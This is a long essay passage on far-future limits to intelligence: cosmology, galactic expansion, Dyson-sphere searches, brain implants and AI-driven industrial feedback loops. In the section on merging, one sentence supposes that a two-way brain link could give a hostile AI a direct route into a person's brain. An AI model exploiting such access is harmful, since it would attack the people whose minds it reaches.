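In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If this continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point. Tipler accepts this and says life would then eventually die out.

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman explained in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that acceleration also undermines Dyson's plan. If the cause is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, the universe will always contain faint radiation at a constant temperature, about 2 × 10^-30 K by their figures. A creature could stay colder only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Once the temperature stops falling, each moment of experience requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments.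 That number can still be enormous. Turning the Sun's entire mass into energy would provide enough for about 10^100 bit erasures at that temperature.

The supply of energy is finite too, because distant galaxies are moving beyond our reach. In a little more than two trillion years, nobody here will be able to detect anything outside the local supercluster.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever, because it requires an alarm clock, which would eventually break while everyone who could repair it was asleep. Reversible computing would not help indefinitely, since a civilisation with finite memory must erase something to store anything new. They allow that life might escape through exotic gravitational effects, such as artificially created "baby universes", but regard these as much more speculative. They point out that creatures with a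 metabolism like ours could in principle last for more than 10^50 years.

The philosopher Clément Vidal describes Dyson's response in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the acceleration continues, but maintained that the core of his argument still holds if life uses analog rather than digital computers. In 1979 he had suggested using the angle between two stars as a memory, since people could measure it to more and more digits as the stars moved apart.

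Tipler responded by proposing that life will stop the acceleration. In his theory, the universe accelerates because it contains more matter than antimatter, so our descendants would gradually cancel the acceleration by annihilating matter for energy. This would have to happen everywhere, including places our descendants can never reach, so Tipler concludes that other civilisations must exist, roughly one in every region 10 billion light years across. He has no observational evidence for them and infers that they exist because his theory fails without them.

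The long-term outlook depends on the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy may be weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Weaker dark energy could remove the temperature floor, but it would not solve the problem with the alarm clocks. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes most models of the universe's future as dead ends for life.

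### Three hundred years, or billions

Kurzweil's timescale could be much shorter. In his 2002 talk, he said that after intelligence saturates the solar system, it will spread slowly if nothing can travel faster than light, but will saturate the whole universe within 300 years if it can get around that limit. He got the 300-year figure by assuming that computing capacity grows a thousandfold per decade, which gives a factor of 10^90 in thirty decades. Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10^90 bits.

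The region around the Sun has about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so a wave of machines travelling at the speed of light for a century would reach roughly 15,000 stars. If each star supported as much computing as the Sun, capacity would increase by a factor of about 10^4, compared with 10^30 over the same period at Kurzweil's rate. Exponential growth therefore has to stop soon after the solar system is full, unless there is a way around the speed of light.

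Kurzweil suggests wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant regions of space. He emphasises that this is a conjecture, and he correctly says that experiments with entangled particles transmit only randomness, not information. He argues that if shortcuts exist, a sufficiently intelligent civilisation will find and master them. But in 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne showed that keeping a wormhole open for travellers would require matter with negative energy density, and nobody knows how to produce nearly enough of it. The 300-year date therefore depends on shortcuts that may not exist, while the slow case needs only very good engineering.

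### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe what that engineering might involve. They assume that people can eventually copy anything found in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and can automate any task they know how to perform. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Robots use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it becomes mirrors and other equipment for a Dyson swarm. The growing swarm beams energy back to Mercury, so the robots can mine faster.

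They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they receive and that a tenth of that goes into launching material, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the planet becomes reflectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre. With these numbers, one square kilometre of collectors could launch enough material in five years for about 670 more square kilometres. The main delay is the five years they allow for turning rock into working collectors and moving them into orbit.

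Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The swarm would cover about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, so its area would have to double 55 times, or about once every seven months on average.

The schedule has a problem with heat. Removing most of Mercury in four years would take about 1.4 × 10^22 watts for the launches alone. If only 1 percent of that power heated the ground, the surface would reach about 2,400 K and melt. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a concern but leave it out of their calculation. Dismantling Mercury might therefore take thousands of years instead of decades. This hardly affects their main conclusion, because the journeys to other galaxies take millions or billions of years.

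Next, the swarm would power electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, which starts building more machines on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, based on the acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Most of the probe's launch mass is fuel for slowing down.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
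|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time for the swarm to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

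The last row uses the mass of a replicator that Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. With this mass the project takes far longer, but even 11,400 years is short compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the plan. A probe at 99 percent of light speed would not survive hitting a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would raise the number needed for each of the most distant galaxies from 40 to almost 10^15. Self-replication is also a large assumption, since nobody has built a machine that can make all its own parts from raw rock.

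Even the fastest probes could reach only about 2 percent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe, because the expansion of space carries the rest away too quickly. Intelligence will therefore never saturate the whole universe unless Kurzweil's shortcuts exist.

### Why does nobody seem to be there?

If people could do all this, older civilisations could have done it already. Tipler calculated that self-copying probes could visit every star system in the Milky Way within 100 million years, even with today's rockets. The galaxy is about a hundred times that old. Armstrong and Sandberg extended the argument to other galaxies. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

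This puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is especially serious for Kurzweil because he says a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to filling its part of the cosmos with intelligence. If there were millions of civilisations, many would be millions or billions of years ahead of us, and he thinks we would have noticed them. One might choose to hide, but he finds it hard to believe that all would. He concludes that there are probably no others and that humanity is "in the lead".

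His conclusion assumes that technology leads to saturation, which is the claim in question. Civilisations could be common but rarely or never saturate anything, and that would explain the silence just as well. He adds that if we were not first, we would not be here to discuss it, but that is true only if an earlier civilisation would have prevented us from evolving.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues turned this last idea into a model. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it becomes technologically advanced. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant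 future, and humanity looks surprisingly early.

They explain this with "grabby" civilisations, which expand, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Any civilisation that evolves in an empty region must therefore do so before the grabby ones arrive. The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with six as their middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations originate. They infer from the empty sky that these civilisations expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light.

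A civilisation that expands at close to the speed of light is hard to see until it has almost arrived, because it follows closely behind its own light. Suppose a civilisation starts to expand a billion light years away. At half the speed of light, it would arrive a billion years after its first light did, so observers here would have a billion years to see it coming. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they would have only about 110 million years.

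Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Kurzweil instead concludes from the empty sky that nobody else is out there. Hanson and colleagues' model can explain the empty sky, but this doesn't confirm the model, because the empty sky is one of its inputs. The case for humanity being early weakens if planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would matter only if advanced life must evolve under conditions much like Earth's.

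The futurist John Smart offers a different explanation in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns towards "inner space", computing with ever smaller and denser structures until it ends up in something like a black hole and disappears from view. This resembles the "in" half of Kurzweil's growth without the "out" half. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart allows for brief broadcasts or subtle engineering by young civilisations in small parts of a few galaxies, but expects these to be rare exceptions.

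Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that civilisations that have no contact with each other would all end up behaving the same way. Every group within each civilisation would have to go along with that behaviour, including explorers, religious minorities and people trying to escape their government. One such group with a few spare probes could start an expansion. Smart's hypothesis also does not explain why a civilisation that likes dense computers would leave nearly all of its star's energy unused, when it could build both the computers and a Dyson swarm.

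Expansion might also happen without anyone noticing. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation could place machines around every star just to stop rivals from taking over, and use very little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar argument about autonomous machines, and says astronomers should look for artefacts and faint signs of technology as well as galaxies whose energy someone has harvested.

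### Looking for waste heat

A computer that uses a star's light must eventually radiate the same amount of energy as heat. At 300 K, most of this heat is infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, so astronomers can look for stars and galaxies that are unusually bright in infrared compared with visible light.

In 2009 Richard Carrigan published a search for Dyson spheres among about 11,000 infrared sources recorded by the IRAS satellite, and found only a few weak candidates. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues used data from a later satellite, WISE, to examine about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. About 50 galaxies emitted enough infrared to be consistent with a civilisation converting more than 50 percent, but dust warmed by young stars produces the same effect.

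Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million individual stars within roughly 1,000 light years for signs of partial Dyson spheres, using WISE data combined with the Gaia and 2MASS star catalogues. Computer filters reduced these to a few hundred. The researchers then inspected the images and rejected most of the remaining stars, often because light from a neighbouring object had contaminated the measurement. Seven candidates were left, all red dwarfs. Dust discs could produce a similar infrared glow, but they are rare around stars of this type.

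A more ordinary explanation is that distant galaxies lie almost directly behind the stars. WISE produces blurry images, so such a galaxy can make a star seem to glow in the infrared. Later in 2024, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves of this kind, but galaxies with active black holes do. The three astronomers argued that dusty background galaxies are common enough to also account for the other candidates. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one source, which showed a distant galaxy with an active black hole. The other four candidates still need sharper infrared images to show whether the extra light comes from the star or from something behind it.

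In 2024, Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg also searched about 4.9 million stars, most of them broadly like the Sun, and found 53 with unexpectedly strong infrared emission. The emission was similar in strength to that from known debris discs, which can form when planets or large asteroids collide.

The galaxy survey gives the strongest evidence about saturation. A galaxy in Kurzweil's end state would turn nearly all its starlight into heat, so it should be easy to spot if its computers run near room temperature. The survey found none among 100,000 galaxies, which suggests that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies like these are in that state. But this share is how often technological civilisations arise multiplied by how often they saturate their galaxies, and both numbers are unknown. If every galaxy had produced a civilisation long ago, saturation would have to be extremely rare, but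 if only one galaxy in a million had, the survey would probably have found nothing even if saturation always followed.

The survey could also miss several kinds of saturated galaxy. Computers at 30 K would emit most of their heat at around 100 micrometres, far beyond the longest wavelength WISE could detect. Astronomers see a galaxy 500 million light years away as it was 500 million years ago, so they would not yet know if a civilisation had filled it since.

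These searches also provide very little evidence about takeoff. A superintelligence could run in a few large data centres on its home planet for a billion years, and its waste heat would be far too faint for any of these surveys to detect.

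## Joining human brains to machines, 1988 to today

Merging humans with machines takes far less energy than any project in space, because a brain runs on about 20 watts. The hard part is reaching the neurons without destroying them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described an operation that destroys neurons only after a computer has taken over their functions.

The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and places its hand, which is fitted with microscopic instruments, on the brain. The instruments map the top layer and record how its neurons fire. The surgeon then writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the patient. Electrodes in the hand can override the real neurons with the program's output, and the patient can press a button to switch between the two. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent,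 removes the layer and starts on the next one. At the end the skull is empty, the mind runs on the computer, and the body dies.

Philosophers usually discuss a version in which neurons are replaced one at a time, which Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested in 1980. Moravec also proposed a gentler method. Surgeons would cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, and connect the ends to a computer. At first the computer would only pass messages across and learn from them. Later it would add its own messages and take over more of the brain's functions as the brain aged.

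In 1993 Vinge thought links to the brain were feasible at low data rates, because people can learn to use a connection even if it does not reach precisely chosen neurons. He wrote that 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. A fast link that adds to the brain's existing pathways would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

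Kurzweil's nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries, which pass within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron. In his 2024 book, he expects that in the 2030s they will link the upper layers of the cortex to outside computers that work like extra layers of cortex. Judging by the last two decades of nanotechnology, that date is very optimistic. The nearest existing device is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes made by the company Synchron. Surgeons guide it through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex that is roughly a thousand times as wide as a capillary.

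### What implants do in late 2026

By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). One of them is Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that his implant has four arrays with 256 electrodes in the brain area that coordinates speech.

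When Harrell tries to speak, software turns the activity of his neurons into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains that the system shows the words on a screen and speaks them in a digital copy of his former voice. He can also move a cursor to correct mistakes.

Nicholas Card and colleagues published almost two years of results from Harrell's home in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. In structured tests, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. In daily use, he rated 92 percent of the sentences at least mostly correct. Harrell has gone back to full-time work.

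Two other patients typed by trying to move their fingers. The faster one, who has a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6 percent, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, has more users than these research projects. Its implant sits in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed a pivotal trial, which supplies the main evidence for approving a device. Patients use the implant to control computers and robotic arms.

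Durability was a problem at first. After threads pulled back from the first patient's brain, Musk said that only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports Neuralink's claims that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious harm. A young patient might need an implant for fifty years, but nobody has yet used this one for three, because the first patient had his operation in January 2024.

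### Sound, proteins and living cells

If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes recorded one neuron, the implant would record about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons. Several companies hope to cover more of the brain with ultrasound. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them, and sound waves that bounce off the red blood cells reveal the change.

Functional ultrasound has a resolution of about 100 micrometres, according to Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*. A cube that size contains dozens of neurons on average, so the signal blends their activity. It also arrives one to two seconds late because blood responds slowly, whereas people in conversation typically answer each other in about a fifth of a second.

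The skull is another obstacle. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from the start-up Aleph, includes a detailed image of blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. The company has not yet shown that it can read thoughts this way.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to use proteins that make the activity of neurons easier to detect with ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company has raised $252 million but has not explained how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

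Neuralink has also patented an interface made of living cells. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals back, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). This might avoid pushing tissue aside with threads, but the patent isn't evidence that the device works.

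### Restoring an ability or adding one

Harrell could think clearly before his operation, and the implant gave him a way to express his thoughts. The other implants described above do much the same. For example, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, reports that Neuralink's British study enrolled seven people who had great difficulty using a computer or phone by hand. None of these results shows that an implant makes anyone more intelligent.

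Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". This is plausible for the hardware, since a speech implant could also let a healthy person write messages silently. But implants for speech and movement use commands the brain already produces, which software only has to recognise. A device that raised intelligence would have to help with understanding or planning, and nobody knows what signals would do that.

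Work on memory has come closest to enhancement. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in people who already had electrodes there because of epilepsy. They modelled the activity patterns that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the region with those patterns. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35 percent. Epilepsy often impairs memory, however, so this may be another restored function, and better recall of pictures in a test is far short of superhuman thought.

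Devices that send information to the brain also have far fewer channels than the nerves they assist. In a trial published in 2025, the PRIMA retinal implant improved the vision of 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year of follow-up. The implant has 378 pixels, whereas a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres.

### Ten bits per second

A faster connection would be of little use if people cannot think of things to send quickly enough. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits per second is equivalent to choosing among 1,024 such options each second.

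A fast typist produces 120 words, or about 600 characters, per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Other tasks give similar rates. An expert who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises its arrangement in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the expert takes in about 12 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits per second.

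The same method gives rough figures for implants.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, best typing speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant, average | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

For cursor control, Neuralink reports a record of 11.32 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Researchers normally calculate this kind of score as

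log₂(N − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) / time

where N is the number of targets on the screen. With 1,025 targets, each correct choice counts for 10 bits, so the record would require only slightly more than one correct choice per second. The score depends on the task and is not directly comparable with the figures for text. Still, the best implants now roughly match a mouse, and patients benefit from links far slower than the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind.

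The electrodes themselves can carry more data. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims over 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. That figure comes from decoding sounds played to sheep, so it measures the hardware and doesn't show how quickly a person can make decisions.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the nervous system does. A person who trips on a kerb makes rapid corrections with dozens of muscles while still talking. Counting those signals would give a much higher rate. This is a good objection to using the estimate as a measure of the whole brain, but few people want an implant to share their balance signals with a computer.

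Someone who imagines a house may need an hour to describe it, and an interface that read the mental image directly could save most of that time. Zheng and Meister suspect that such images contain less detail than they seem to, since people often cannot report details they thought they had seen. Nobody has settled how much information an imagined house contains.

The number of bits also has little to do with their importance. A single yes can approve a project that took years to plan.

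People draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. Social Capital, an investment firm, compares the brain to a fibre-optic connection that can reply only through a dial-up modem, and concludes that it needs an upgrade. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, so he could use a telephone instead. Memorising a Rubik's cube requires hardly any movement and is about as slow as typing, which suggests that much of the limit lies in thinking. Social Capital would be right if the bottleneck were in the muscles.

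### Would merging help people keep up?

In 2017 Musk argued that people would probably have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the main obstacle was how slowly they get information out of their heads. Altman wrote the same year that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, gave a different reason when he told Core Memory that he considers an interface as important as human-level AI because it would help people understand and enjoy what AI makes possible. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) likewise describes brain interfaces as a natural way to use AI.

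Musk's reason, unlike Blania's, requires humans to match machines. Bostrom answered this kind of argument in *Superintelligence*. The eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex interprets. People are limited by how fast they can make sense of information. More data would not help much unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that understand it, and a device that could do all of that understanding would itself be a human-level AI. A computer also cannot simply download a concept into someone's head, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

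Suppose a task requires one second of work from a person and one second from an AI. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the pair finishes in 1.001 seconds, about half the original time. An AI that does both parts at that speed needs only 0.002 seconds, so it is about 500 times as fast as the pair. Further improvements to the AI would hardly speed up the pair.

Supporters of merging can reply that the person needs to make only the big decisions, just as a company director does not check every invoice. But a keyboard is enough for making a few big decisions a day. Brain surgery would be worthwhile only if the implant conveyed something that words and pictures cannot, such as what a person would want in situations nobody has thought to ask about. An interface might do this one day, though a two-way link would also give a hostile AI a direct route into the brain.

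### A billion parts machine to one part brain

Kurzweil expects merging to multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. If that means computing power, and the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, the machine part would perform about 10^25 per second. If the brain sends it 10 bits per second, the machine would perform 10^24 calculations for each bit it receives, which would take the brain about three years. With Vinge's link of a million bits per second, the machine would still perform as many calculations per bit as the brain does in almost 17 minutes.

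Removing the brain would reduce the total capacity by a billionth, which is like taking three seconds out of a century. The human could still matter despite the brain's relative size. The hypothalamus makes up only about 0.3 percent of the brain, yet it regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. A biological brain could similarly set the goals of a vast machine, as in Brin's neo-neocortex. But the designers would have to make the machine depend on the brain in this way, and they would be under pressure to stop because machines that didn't have to wait for a slow human would outcompete theirs.

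By Bernal's test of dense connections, a person and a computer connected by 1,024 electrodes are clearly two systems rather than one mind. The two halves of a brain are connected by about 200,000 times as many fibres as there are electrodes. When surgeons cut those fibres to treat severe epilepsy, the halves sometimes act independently, with one hand undoing what the other has just done.

Kurzweil would still call the result human, because he thinks extending our reach is what makes us human. By that standard, a stand-alone AI built by people would be human too, so a person who hopes to survive a merger presumably wants more than for the result to count as human.

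### Is it still the same person?

Chalmers imagines a person whose surgeons replace 1 percent of their brain each month with parts that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain remains. Yet the patient seems to be the same person at the end of each month as at the start. If so, they are also the same person after all 100 months.

The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but after enough removals the heap is gone, so the argument needs more than small steps. Chalmers also relies on continuity, since the patient can stay conscious and behave normally throughout. If experience faded along the way, the patient would still describe bright colours and sharp pains while hardly experiencing them, which Chalmers finds implausible. He considers gradual replacement the safest form of uploading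 (transferring a mind to a computer), but not certain to preserve the person.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who tries to merge with AI may die without anyone noticing, because the successor would sincerely claim to be the same person. Moravec had argued that a person is a pattern and survives if the pattern does. Schneider objects that a scanner could copy the pattern while the original person is still alive. Two people would then have the same pattern, but they could not both be the original, so having the right pattern is not enough for survival.

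This objection works well against copying, but gradual replacement leaves only one candidate, whose brain is continuous with the original. Schneider has a second objection for that case. If a person is a pattern, a big enough improvement might destroy that pattern, and nobody can say how big it would have to be. She also thinks it is an open question whether chips can support consciousness.

The philosopher Mark Walker answers the first objection by comparing a person to a novel. Two printed copies are the same novel, so two copies of a person could both be that person. But while a reader does not care which copy of a novel is burned, someone about to enter a destructive scanner has good reason to care which copy of them is destroyed.

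Derek Parfit offered a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before Schneider's book. He argued that what matters in survival is that memories, intentions and character carry over, which they can do to varying degrees, and not identity itself. On his view, we don't need to find the exact point at which an enhanced person stops being the original, just as there is no exact age at which a child becomes someone quite different. His answer may be little comfort to a person who wants to know whether they will wake up.

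Adding hardware without removing neurons avoids the problem of replacement, so today's patients don't need to worry about it. Expanding a mind still raises Schneider's question about big changes. Vinge asked how much a mind that had grown enormously could still feel for the person it used to be. At Kurzweil's ratio, all the early human memories would survive, but they might matter to the new mind only about as much as one afternoon in infancy matters to an adult.

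### What biology has to allow

A deep merger needs an interface that brain tissue will tolerate for decades. Scar tissue forms around electrodes and weakens the signal, and the brain moves inside the skull. In June 2026 Neuralink inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open, which may make the operation safer. Healthy people will probably demand much lower risks than patients who cannot speak.

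Coverage has improved slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes records one neuron, growth at that rate would take about 70 years to reach a million neurons and more than 180 years to reach the whole brain. In a statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* (2026), Merge Labs says that bandwidth and coverage must rise by several orders of magnitude, and hopes to achieve this by using molecules instead of wires.

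Heat also limits the number of devices. If Kurzweil's nanobots numbered ten billion and each used a billionth of a watt, they would add 10 watts of heat to the 20 or so that the brain already produces, and the blood would have to carry it away. The brain would also need time to learn to use its new connections, just as children need years to learn to read even though their visual system already works.

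On present evidence, AI without implants will almost certainly reach human level first, if anything does. In an interview with Big Think, Kurzweil said that merging requires first an artificial intelligence equal to ours, and then the nanotechnology to put it inside bodies and brains. AI could speed up the second step by designing proteins and decoding brain signals, and speech implants already depend on machine learning. But developers can test a new AI model within hours, while it takes years to learn whether an implant keeps working. Merger could come first only if AI progress stalled, or governments stopped it, for several decades.

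## Automated industry, energy and computing in orbit, 2023 to today

A takeoff could begin on existing chips, but it may stall without more or better ones, which require factories, power stations and mines. In podcast interviews in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described how AI and robots could take over this industrial work too. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divided takeoff into three feedback loops.

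In the software loop, AI writes better AI. In the chip design loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, then build and run more chip factories. Better chips, or more of them, can run more AI systems that do research, which speeds up all three loops.

The table gives recent doubling times, two of them from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). The fourth column gives the chance that, once AI does all the work, the loop alone makes each advance come faster than the last.

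| Loop | Recent doubling time | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A year or less (efficiency of algorithms) | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip design | About 2 years (computing per dollar) | Many months to make the new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | About 1 year (Nvidia's AI chip revenue) | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 on Earth, 10^14 with all the Sun's energy |

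Davidson and colleagues stress that these numbers are very rough and ignore obstacles such as regulation. They rate chip production highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. They put the chance at 90 percent for all three loops together.

They think the delays make a takeoff within hours or days, which Bostrom had considered possible, very unlikely. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. Such a takeoff would probably spread power more widely, because many countries mine materials and make industrial equipment, while one company could own the best software.

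### Where the ceilings come from

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the last column. A person uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime. If the first AI to match top experts takes 10^29 operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10^5-fold improvement. Better teaching material and learning methods might multiply that by another 10^4 to 10^10. The middle of that range gives a total improvement of 10^12, but the range is little more than a guess.

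Energy limits how far chip design can improve. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. The Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, so if each operation takes about ten erasures, as Forethought assumes, chips could become a few million times more efficient. Getting down to ten erasures per operation would require largely reversible circuits. Conventional chips need hundreds of steps per operation and a margin against thermal noise, so they may be able to improve only a few thousandfold.

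The supply of power limits production. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Their share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so the power available to AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's light would multiply that by another billion. A takeoff that went that far would end in a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, as the merger scenarios do.

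### Factories that build factories

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories, robots and power plants build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion and to have three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and giving advice. This direction might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers. Finally, molecular machines of the kind Drexler proposed replace the robots.

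They estimate the robots' initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American factories, which produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year. At that rate they could reproduce themselves in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran them day and night. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Accounting for the time and expense of building new factories raises this estimate to about a year.

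The ceiling is again sunlight. With 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, people could run 10^14 robots at 100 watts each. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, or 30 doublings. At one doubling a year, this takes 30 years. But if experience makes robots cheaper, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the total is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) years

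which is less than six years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly robot-making improves.

The time robots take to double in number cannot keep shrinking without limit. The most optimistic version of Davidson and Hadshar's calculation ends with robots doubling in less than a second, which is far too fast for machines that have to mine metal. They use animals as a more sensible guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. If robots could double no faster than every six weeks, the 30 doublings would take nearly eight years.

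### How fast can an economy copy itself?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, based his estimate on much better data: government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. John von Neumann had shown how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. His method finds a mix of industries in which steel, machinery, power and everything else grow at the same rate, so that none runs short.

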